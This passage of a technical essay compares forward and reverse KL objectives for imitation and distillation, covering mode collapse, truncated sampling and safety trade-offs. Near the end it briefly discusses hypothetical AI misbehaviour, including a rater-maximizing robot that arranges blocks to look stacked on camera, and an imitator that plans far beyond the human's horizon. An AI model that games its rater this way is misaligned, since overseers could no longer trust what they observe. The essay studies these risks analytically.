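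On this measure, forward KL did better than reverse KL in the experiments of Piskorz and colleagues, as its reputation for covering behavior suggests. Song and Zheng report a related result from a study that compared distillation with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method. The distilled students had a competitive pass@1 but a lower pass@16, and training with several correct demonstrations did not fully restore the missing solutions. But pass@k counts only correct answers, so it would not change if a student dropped one of two correct methods, or fall if a student added a rare and dangerous kind of wrong answer.

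Entropy measures how widely a model spreads probability over all tokens, right or wrong. In *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026), tokens with an entropy of at least 1, where the model was quite uncertain, made up 18.5% of the teacher's tokens but only 6.8% of the student's after on-policy distillation with reverse KL. Zucchet and Linderman varied the divergence and the source of the training text separately, and found that token-level reverse KL lowered the entropy but training on the student's own text did not.

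The forward KL experiments tested the identity described earlier, by which the part of the divergence that training cannot remove reappears as extra randomness. The identity implies that a converged model's entropy equals its training loss, and the experiments confirmed this for language models after pretraining and after supervised fine-tuning. If human text had an entropy of 1.5 nats per token and a model's loss stopped falling at 2, the model would be as random as an even choice among 7.4 tokens, compared with 4.5 for people. Larger models reach a lower loss, so they are less random.

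This also tests moment matching in language models, since the identity means that one function, the model's own log-probability, has the same average over human tokens as over the model's. A model could satisfy the identity and still be too random in half of all contexts and too certain in the other half.

Direct ratings of diversity give less clear results. Wu and colleagues distilled a LLaMA model with 6.7 billion parameters into one with 1.1 billion. GPT-4 then rated the diversity of each set of five answers to the same question, and the quality of each answer, out of 10.

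| Training loss | Diversity | Quality | Overlap with human answers (Rouge-L) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 5.23 | 4.98 | 22.2 |
| Reverse KL | 5.30 | 5.63 | 24.0 |
| Equal mix | 5.18 | 5.36 | 24.1 |
| Adaptive mix | 5.51 | 5.72 | 24.4 |

Reverse KL did not produce less diverse answers by this measure. But five answers are too few to show whether a model has lost an uncommon behavior. If a teacher does something in 10% of its answers, a perfect copy would never do it in 59% of five-answer sets.

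The last column comes closer to measuring imitation of humans because it uses 500 test questions with answers that people wrote. Forward and reverse KL did not always rank in the same order. With GPT-2 as the teacher, forward KL scored 23.5 and reverse KL 22.6. A score based on one human answer per question also favors a model that always gives the most common answer over one that reproduces the variety of human answers. If 70% of people answer a question with A and 30% with B, a model that always answers A agrees with a randomly chosen person 70% of the time, while a model that reproduces the human split exactly agrees only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). To find out whether a model reproduces minority answers, researchers need to collect many human answers to each question and compare their proportions with the model's.

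### Mixed and skewed losses

Because forward KL can add too much and reverse KL can drop too much, some researchers combine them. Wu and colleagues divide the teacher's tokens into a head, made up of the most likely tokens up to half of the total probability, and a tail. Their adaptive mix gives forward KL more weight where the student's errors are mostly in the head, and reverse KL more weight where they are mostly in the tail. On their largest test set it scored 31.1, compared with 30.5 for an equal mix, 27.9 for reverse KL and 26.9 for forward KL. *ToDi*, by Jung, Yoon and colleagues, adjusts the mix for each token, because forward KL is better at raising probabilities that are too low and reverse KL is better at lowering those that are too high.

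Generalized Jensen–Shannon losses move gradually from one direction of KL to the other as a weight λ goes from 0 to 1. In Zucchet and Linderman's toy model, the student also changes gradually with λ early in training, but at convergence its entropy drops abruptly at some value of λ. The driving example from earlier has a similar abrupt change. Under an equal mix of the two KL divergences, M, the policy that crashes in 30% of trips, has a loss of 0.56, while L, which nearly always goes left, has a loss of 0.79. M remains the best policy until the weight on forward KL falls below about 30%, when L becomes the best. The change is abrupt because only three policies are available, so no mixture of losses can produce a compromise between them.

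*E$^2$-OPSD* (2026) also lists skewed divergences as an alternative. A skewed forward KL compares the teacher with a blend of teacher and student, αp + (1 − α)q, instead of the student alone. Because the blend is always at least αp, the log ratio cannot exceed log(1/α), which is 2.3 when α = 0.1. A skewed reverse KL similarly blends a little of the student into the teacher.

The cap makes training steadier, but it also replaces the infinite penalty in each ordinary divergence with a finite one. With α = 0.1, a student that drops a behavior the teacher shows 10% of the time, and otherwise copies the teacher, has a skewed forward KL of 0.14 nats. The skewed reverse KL is also 0.14 nats for a student that spends 10% of its time on something the teacher never does.

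### Repetition and partial comparisons

On-policy distillation can fail in a way that barely affects its loss. Fu and colleagues distilled OpenThinker3-7B into Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and found that the student sometimes got stuck repeating the same text. Once the repetition starts, the teacher also gives the next repeat a high probability, so the loss on those tokens is low. This is related to a result by Liu and colleagues, who proved that training on the imitator's own trajectories can retain a bad policy.

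Even the exact reverse KL between whole responses penalizes such loops only weakly, as it does other rare events. If the teacher falls into a loop once in 10,000 responses, the student does so every time, and the two behave alike inside it, the reverse KL is 9.2 nats per response, or less than 0.01 nats per token over 1,000 tokens.

The standard method makes matters worse by ignoring how each token affects later ones. Fu and colleagues show a practical reason for this shortcut: the worst-case variance of the updates grows with the square of the response length, rather than the fourth power as in the exact method. At 1,000 tokens, the fourth power is a million times the square.

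Most implementations simplify further by comparing the student and teacher only on the token the student produced at each position. Fu and colleagues instead compare them on the K tokens the teacher considers most likely, after rescaling both sets of probabilities to add to 1. They also generate the student's text with top-p sampling, which excludes unlikely tokens, and mask special tokens that the two models encode differently.

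| Model | Average over five mathematics tests |
|---|---|
| Student before distillation | 28.2 |
| Comparison on the sampled token | 36.4 |
| The same, with special tokens masked | 40.7 |
| Comparison on the top K tokens, no masking | 41.7 |
| Teacher | 56.0 |

Fixing the token mismatch alone can produce more than half of the improvement, so poor results from on-policy distillation are not always evidence against reverse KL.

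Rescaling can hide how often the student chooses tokens the teacher avoids, which matters for safety. Suppose the teacher gives its top two tokens, *a* and *b*, about 60% and 40% of the probability. A student that chooses *a* 54% of the time, *b* 36% of the time and other tokens 10% of the time has zero loss, because rescaling turns its 54% and 36% into 60% and 40%. The full reverse KL would penalize this student heavily. Zucchet and Linderman describe another version that groups all the excluded tokens into one extra category. If the teacher gives this category 0.1%, the same student's loss is 0.37 nats. Two methods called truncated reverse KL can therefore differ on whether they penalize such choices.

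### Reinforcement learning and minority answers

Even if an imitator keeps minority answers, KL-regularized reinforcement learning can remove them afterward. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* works out what this kind of training would produce if it succeeded perfectly. Let p₀(y) be the probability of answer y under the reference model (here, the imitator), R(y) its reward and β the strength of the penalty. The best policies are

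reverse-KL penalty: q(y) ∝ p₀(y) exp(R(y)/β)

forward-KL penalty: q(y) = β p₀(y)/(Λ − R(y)),

where Λ is the number above the highest reward that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

To see what these formulas imply for a minority answer, suppose the reference model has learned that 70% of people answer A and 30% answer B, and a reward model scores A at 1.0 and B at 0.9.

| β | Share of B with a reverse-KL penalty | Share of B with a forward-KL penalty |
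|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 26% | 26% |
| 0.05 | 5.5% | 10.8% |
| 0.01 | 0.002% | 2.8% |
| 0.001 | about 10<sup>−44</sup> | 0.3% |

The paper describes 0.001 as a commonly used penalty strength. At that setting, a small difference in reward makes B rare under either penalty, and the paper concludes that coverage depends mainly on the rewards, the reference probabilities and β. The direction of the KL penalty still affects how rare B becomes. With a weak forward-KL penalty, B's share shrinks in proportion to β, so a user might still see it occasionally, whereas with a reverse-KL penalty it practically disappears. Optimizing a reward with a forward-KL penalty differs from minimizing forward KL to a fixed target, so the usual description of forward KL as mass-covering doesn't automatically apply.

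If A and B have equal rewards, both formulas keep the split at 70–30 for any β. The researchers tested equal rewards in actual training by having Qwen2.5-3B output a random integer that is either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for either. Over a range of penalty strengths, however, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up producing a single answer, usually 1, which the original model already favored.

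The weak penalty may explain this. If the reference model chose 1 and 2 equally often, a model that always said 1 would have a reverse KL of log 2, or 0.69 nats. With β = 0.001, the penalty would be only 0.0007, while the reward for a correct answer is 1. Once training drifts toward one answer by chance, the penalty does very little to reverse it. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise attributes the pressure toward collapse to maximizing average reward; a KL penalty only counteracts that pressure.

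The remedy in the mode-collapse paper is to raise the reward of good answers that are unlikely under the reference model, just enough to make all good answers equally likely at the optimum. With this change, many runs of the integer task produced 1 and 2 about equally often. The researchers also trained a small chat model on creative requests and counted its meaningfully distinct answers.

| Model | Distinct answers | Semantic diversity |
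|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 4.01 | 0.220 |
| GRPO | 3.96 | 0.193 |
| RLOO (another common method) | 3.88 | 0.192 |
| Adjusted rewards, reverse-KL penalty | 4.14 | 0.186 |
| Adjusted rewards, forward-KL penalty | 4.62 | 0.193 |

The number of distinct answers rose, most clearly with the forward-KL penalty, but diversity of meaning stayed below its original level. More variety can also make the model less faithful to people. In the example with A and B, the adjustment would turn a 70–30 split into 50–50 if both answers counted as good. An answer that one person in a thousand gives would likewise become as common as the majority's, which is undesirable if people avoid it for a reason the reward model misses.

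### Truncated sampling

Engineers can also correct a mass-covering model after training by changing how they sample from it. Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely next tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Both methods discard all other tokens and rescale the probabilities of the kept ones to sum to 1.

Truncated sampling suits the errors that forward KL tends to leave in text. Suppose a model gives 0.1% of its probability at each step to tokens that no person would write there, spread over thousands of them. About 63% of its 1,000-token responses would contain at least one such token, and the rest of the response would continue from that mistake. Top-p sampling with p = 0.9 would normally remove all of these tokens. It would also raise the probability of each remaining token, by a factor of at most 1/0.9 ≈ 1.11. This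 bound on the likelihood ratio means that the reverse KL from the truncated model to the original is at most log(1/0.9) ≈ 0.105 nats at each step.

But a low-probability token may be a legitimate minority answer. Suppose 92% of people answer a question with "yes" and 8% with "no", and a model has learned these proportions exactly. Nucleus sampling with p = 0.9 will then always produce "yes". Because the rest of the response depends on this first token, whatever people who answer "no" would have said next is lost too. Sampling can thus remove minority answers that training with forward KL had preserved.

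Truncation also misses errors that a model makes often. The driving policy M goes left 35% of the time, goes right 35% of the time and crashes 30% of the time. With p = 0.9, all three actions stay and M still crashes 30% of the time. With p = 0.7, the crashes disappear, but truncation would also remove a legitimate action that ranked third. Truncation doesn't help with harm that consists of individually likely tokens either, such as a fluent answer that contains bad advice.

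Sampling settings also affect the experimental comparisons. Zhang and colleagues evaluated their Countdown models with p = 0.7 and k = 50, and their GSM8K models with p = 0.95 and k = 50. This filter may explain some of the fine-tuned students' good results, because it removes the unlikely tokens to which forward KL gives too much probability. The accuracy figures apply to the model with its sampling rule, and the same weights could behave quite differently when sampled from the full distribution.

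## Arguments over which leftover error is safer

The theorems and experiments describe which errors each objective tends to leave, but how safe an error is depends on the harm it causes. Researchers disagree about which errors are safer partly because they have different tasks in mind.

### Repeating something a human has done

Ke and colleagues argue that an imitator that cannot match its demonstrator can "fail elegantly and safely" by repeating one of the things the demonstrator does. A car that always passes a tree on the left is predictable, and its trips resemble some of those in the recordings. The researchers recommend reverse KL for this reason.

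The argument holds only if each of the demonstrator's behaviors is acceptable on its own. Ke and colleagues state a version of this condition when they prefer collapse for tasks where the dominant behavior is desirable. Their main case is an expert with no clear preference between routes, but they also list differences in skill as a reason demonstrations vary. If four drivers in five take a bend too fast and the fifth slows down, an imitator that collapses onto the most common behavior will always take the bend too fast. Ke and colleagues add that the behavior an imitator settles on depends on the mixture in the data and on where training starts, so the engineer does not choose it.

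Some behaviors are acceptable only as part of a mixture. Suppose a tax office audits a random 5% of returns. An imitator that never audits has a reverse KL of only 0.05 nats per return, and no decision it makes looks unusual on its own, because the human auditors also skip 95% of returns. But once taxpayers notice, the threat of an audit no longer deters anyone.

### Minority behavior that prevents harm

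The case for coverage is that a minority behavior may be the cautious one, such as stopping work, asking a question or refusing an order. Losing it matters more when one imitator fills many roles. Suppose an improper order has to pass through 60 employees, and each has an independent 5% chance of refusing it. The chance that at least one refuses is 95%. If all 60 are replaced by copies of an imitator that has dropped refusals, that chance falls to zero.

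Preserving the average refusal rate of 5% may not be enough either. If the copies all react to the same details of an order, they might refuse together in 5% of cases and comply together in the other 95%. Forward KL protects one imitator's refusal rate, but not the independence of different people's decisions.

Research on algorithmic monoculture studies a similar problem, in which many organizations make decisions with the same algorithm. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarizes a 2021 result by Kleinberg and Raghavan that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still lower overall welfare, because its failures are correlated. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) questions whether monoculture makes the same people more likely to be shut out everywhere, and finds that considerations of agency count both for and against it. Losing variety is more serious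 in the improper-order example than in hiring or lending, because a single refusal of the order can stop the harm for everyone. Copying a policy also repeats its added errors in every copy, so a fleet of cars using policy M would crash in 30% of trips wherever it drove.

Later training can make a dropped behavior hard to recover. KL-regularized reinforcement learning tends to shrink minority answers, and *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) shows that this also happens when the reward is learned from people whose preferences differ. If the reference model gives two answers equal probability and the penalty strength β is 0.1, an answer that 40% of people prefer appears only 1.7% of the time. If the reference model is an imitator that never refuses, this training keeps refusals at zero whatever people prefer. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language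 Models with RLHF* (2024) finds that this near-loss of minority answers remains if another f-divergence replaces the KL penalty.

The evidence that language models have lost the cautious human habit of clarifying is mixed. Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, labeled turns in conversation logs. Chatbot users sought or gave clarification in 6% of their turns, compared with 2% for the chatbots. But in a separate data set, people playing the assistant also did so in only 2% of their turns. Other differences were larger. Chatbots gave more than the user had asked for in 45% of their turns, compared with 5% for the human assistants, and they rarely asked follow-up questions.

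*When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) cites earlier work in which models asked for clarification of ambiguous questions less often than people did. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) found that people do not commonly ask either, and that reasoning models ask more. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of KL direction, because chatbots are trained further after they learn to imitate text.

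### A comparison of harms

The driving example can show what the disagreement turns on. Forward KL selects M, which crashes 29 percentage points more often than the human and goes right 4 points less often. Reverse KL selects L, which adds no crashes but goes right 38 points less often. Let *c* be the harm from one added crash and *d* the harm from one lost right turn. The expected harm per trip is then

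M: 0.29*c* + 0.04*d*

L: 0.38*d*

L is safer when 0.29*c* is greater than 0.34*d*, or equivalently when *c* is more than about 1.2*d*. If the right-hand route is just another way around, losing the right turn does almost no harm, so L is much safer.

Now suppose going right is the cautious act, because trucks sometimes come the other way on the left. The harm *d* is then the chance that a lost right turn leads to a collision with a truck, multiplied by the harm of that collision. If hitting a truck is as bad as hitting the obstacle, L is still safer unless more than about 85% of lost right turns end in a collision. If hitting a truck is 100 times as bad, M becomes safer once about 0.85% of them do. Neither KL divergence depends on how likely or how harmful a truck collision is, so each has the same value in both cases.

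Coverage helps less if the human goes right for a reason the imitator cannot detect. Suppose the human goes right on exactly the 39% of trips when a truck is coming, and the imitator has no sensor that detects trucks. M goes right nearly as often as the human, but often on the wrong trips. It goes left on 35% of the trips with a truck, the same rate as on other trips, so it drives toward a truck on 13.7% of all trips, compared with 38.2% for L. If *d* is now the harm from each of these left passes, L is safer when *c* exceeds about 0.85*d*.

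In both truck examples, the safest of the three policies is R, which nearly always goes right and crashes no more often than the human. But all five divergences calculated earlier for this example rank R last, because most of the human's trips go left. An objective that measures only closeness to human behavior gives no extra weight to the minority of trips that are more cautious.

### Constraining the harms that people can name

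Moment matching can select R if the engineer knows which behaviors matter. Suppose one test penalizes crashing more often than the human does, and another penalizes going right less often than the human does. The larger of the two gaps is 0.38 for L, 0.29 for M and zero for R.

An engineer can also add such tests to an ordinary imitation loss. Ke and colleagues suggest a penalty for violating constraints that the expert is known to respect, such as avoiding obstacles. In the driving example, adding λ times the extra crash rate to forward KL makes L score better than M once λ exceeds about 2.8. The forward-KL term still discourages the imitator from dropping human behaviors that no test covers, but here it is too weak to preserve the right turns.

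In *Selective similarity metrics for imitation*, Jessica Taylor (writing as jessicat, 2016) argues for this kind of combination because people care more about some aspects of an imitation than others. Taylor proposes adding together proper scoring rules, which a predictor optimizes by reporting the true probabilities. One rule might reward giving high probability to recorded actions, and another might reward matching moments. The sum is also proper, so an exact copy would still get the best score.

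The main objection is still that tests miss harms nobody thought to name, such as blocking an ambulance. jessicat acknowledges that a system may be acting dangerously wherever it does not do a task as a human would. Learning the tests from data helps only as far as the discriminator can detect what matters. Taylor et al. (2016) give the example of a discriminator that can judge grammar but not content. An imitator trained against it would learn to write grammatical answers that could be wrong.

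Training an imitator on a test it cannot pass can also teach it the wrong behavior. Arbital describes a video game in which the human sometimes collects a star and the machine cannot learn to. Collecting stars may be the best sign a discriminator can use to identify the human player. A machine trained to try for stars could then score very few points, even if it could otherwise have matched the human's score.

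### Against mimicry

Paul Christiano argues in *Against mimicry*, an essay on Arbital, that the problem is more basic than the choice of divergence. A copycat is attractive because it "never does anything you wouldn't do", which would rule out, for example, an elaborate scheme to take over the world. But most machines cannot match human performance exactly in any rich domain, and it is then unclear what mimicry means.

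In Christiano's example, a human stacks blocks in about 3 seconds in 95% of trials, and the pile collapses in the other 5%. A robot needs 10 seconds to stack the blocks, but it can fail in nearly the same way as the human. By many natural definitions, the robot's best imitation is to fail every time, because this maximizes the probability that it does the same thing as the human and makes the two hardest to tell apart.

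The example is a problem for the case for reverse KL, because failing is something the human has done. If the robot's failures look exactly like the human's, always failing has a reverse KL of log 20, or 3.0 nats, while any chance of stacking slowly makes the reverse KL infinite. Forward KL does not help, because the robot never stacks the blocks in 3 seconds and so forward KL is infinite for every policy. If the robot instead succeeded in 1% of fast attempts, forward KL would be finite and lowest when it always tried to be fast, even though it would then fail in 99% of trials. Matching only the success rate would let the robot stack slowly in 95% of trials, but would require it to fail in the other 5%.

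Christiano concludes that the right behavior here is something the human never does, so a guarantee against new behavior would be undesirable even if available. The system's behavior then depends on how it approximates a target it cannot reach. Christiano considers falling back on maximization, in which the system either infers what the human is trying to achieve and pursues that, or maximizes a rater's score for how well its actions reproduce the intended behavior.

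Christiano calls this fallback sensible and the only response people understood at the time, but he still wants to repair imitation to avoid the problems of maximization. Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway* describes one such problem, where a system can't imitate its user but may still be able to manipulate them. For instance, a robot that maximizes a rater's score might learn to arrange the blocks so that they only look stacked on camera.

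Pursuing outcomes helps when the goal is known well enough. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025) shows that a learner can match a demonstrator's reward without cloning the demonstrator, if the true reward belongs to a suitably limited class. But this guarantee covers only what the reward measures, so the learner's behavior may otherwise differ greatly from the demonstrator's.

Christiano proposes changing the demonstration instead of the objective. A human and a machine both attempt the task, and an evaluator guesses which of them produced each result. The machine tries to look like the human, and the human tries to look like the machine while still completing the task. In the block-stacking example, the human would learn to stack slowly, which the robot could then copy. No part of the system is trained to produce results in the outside world, so Christiano considers a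 carefully engineered catastrophe much less likely.

The method takes a lot of human effort, because the demonstrator has to understand which behaviors reveal that a human is acting and find a way to avoid them. It also requires a way of doing the task that both the human and the machine can manage, which they would lack if, for example, the human could only walk and the machine could only crawl. In the driving example, the human could pass on the same side in every demonstration, which would be easy to copy under any of the objectives. The imitator would still lose one of the routes, but a person who knows about the trucks would choose which one.

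David Krueger's post *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019) suggests that an imitator might learn to plan almost like a human, but without the human's limit on how far ahead to look. Suppose a person plans one week ahead and the copy plans indefinitely far ahead. If they act alike on every recorded task because each ends within a week, neither KL divergence nor moment matching would penalize the error. Demonstrations of longer tasks would do more to reveal it than a different objective. Krueger allows that such mistakes may be relatively harmless. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) reply that an advanced learner should be able to distinguish human planning from optimal planning.

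### Long sequences and irreversible harm

The comparison of *c* and *d* treats each trip as a single decision. In a long task, rare errors build up, as the cliff example showed for added actions. Dropping a rare habit can matter just as much. Suppose a person double-checks the work at 5% of steps, and one check is enough to catch a fault that would spoil the result. Over 100 steps, the person checks at least once in 99.4% of tasks, but an imitator that has dropped the habit never checks.

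*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) scores a learner by the product of its chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step, because one irreversible harm can ruin everything that follows, while reversible harms merely add up. Ordinary learning guarantees allow the total number of mistakes to keep growing as long as the average per step goes to zero. A learner that makes 100 mistakes in 10,000 steps errs only 1% of the time, but if each mistake independently has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the learner has only a 0.6% chance of avoiding one.

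Either kind of leftover error can cause irreversible harm. Driving well after a crash does not undo the damage. Engineers can usually restore a lost route by retraining, but a missing warning can also lead to an irreversible accident.

When the harm is reversible, it matters how soon somebody notices the error. If a habit makes up 5% of human behavior but is missing from about 60 independent records of the imitator, an engineer can be 95% confident that the imitator shows it less often than people do. It takes about 3,000 records to have a 95% chance of seeing an added action that occurs at a rate of 0.1%. Dropped habits are therefore easier to detect than added actions if the engineer knows which habits to count. Otherwise, a dropped habit can go unnoticed until an accident that the habit would have prevented, whereas a strange action may attract attention the first time it happens.

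### Asking a human

An imitator that hands uncertain decisions to a person can avoid some errors of both kinds, but this takes the person's time and relies on assumptions about when the imitator can tell that it needs help. Plaut and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, a learner either asks constantly or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, even if its human mentor could always avoid one. They also prove that the learner's added risk of catastrophe and its rate of asking both approach zero as the number of steps grows, under two assumptions. The learner must know a sufficiently simple class of policies that contains the mentor's, and the mentor's action in one situation must be nearly as good in similar ones.

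*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) extends this approach to a learner that must also earn a high reward. Its bound on the total shortfall from the mentor over T steps grows in proportion to T<sup>(2n+1)/(2n+2)</sup>, where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. With ten dimensions, halving the bound on the average shortfall per step takes about 4 million times as many steps. Real tasks may be easier than this worst case, but the guarantee is weak for anything as complicated as driving.

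Misspecification makes it harder to decide when an imitator should ask a human. Taylor et al. discuss "knows what it knows" learning, in which a system answers only when all its plausible hypotheses agree and otherwise asks a human. Its useful guarantees assume that one of the hypotheses is correct. A version that relaxes this assumption can require a number of human answers that grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, even for linear models.

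Agreement among policies can also be misleading. *TAIL-Safe* (2026) tested whether disagreement among five versions of a robot policy could predict failures in 480 episodes of a candy-picking task. Disagreement scored 0.525, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, because the five versions tended to choose the same wrong action.

This affects how useful it is to ask for help. In the driving example, suppose L can hand a trip over to the human for a penalty of *k*. If L can recognize the trips on which the human would go right, asking is worthwhile whenever *k* is less than about *d*. If it can't, it has to hand over trips at random, and each handover restores only 0.38 of a right turn on average. Asking is then worthwhile only if *k* is less than 0.38*d*.

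Asking is itself often a minority behavior, so an imitator trained with reverse KL may drop it. Engineers can avoid this by having a separate part of the system decide when to ask. *When to Ask, When to Answer* tests a small component that decides when an otherwise unchanged language model should ask a clarifying question. The component was better at choosing how many questions to ask than two established reinforcement learning methods. Even a well-timed request is useful only if the system can wait safely for an answer, which a car stopped in the fast lane of a highway cannot do.
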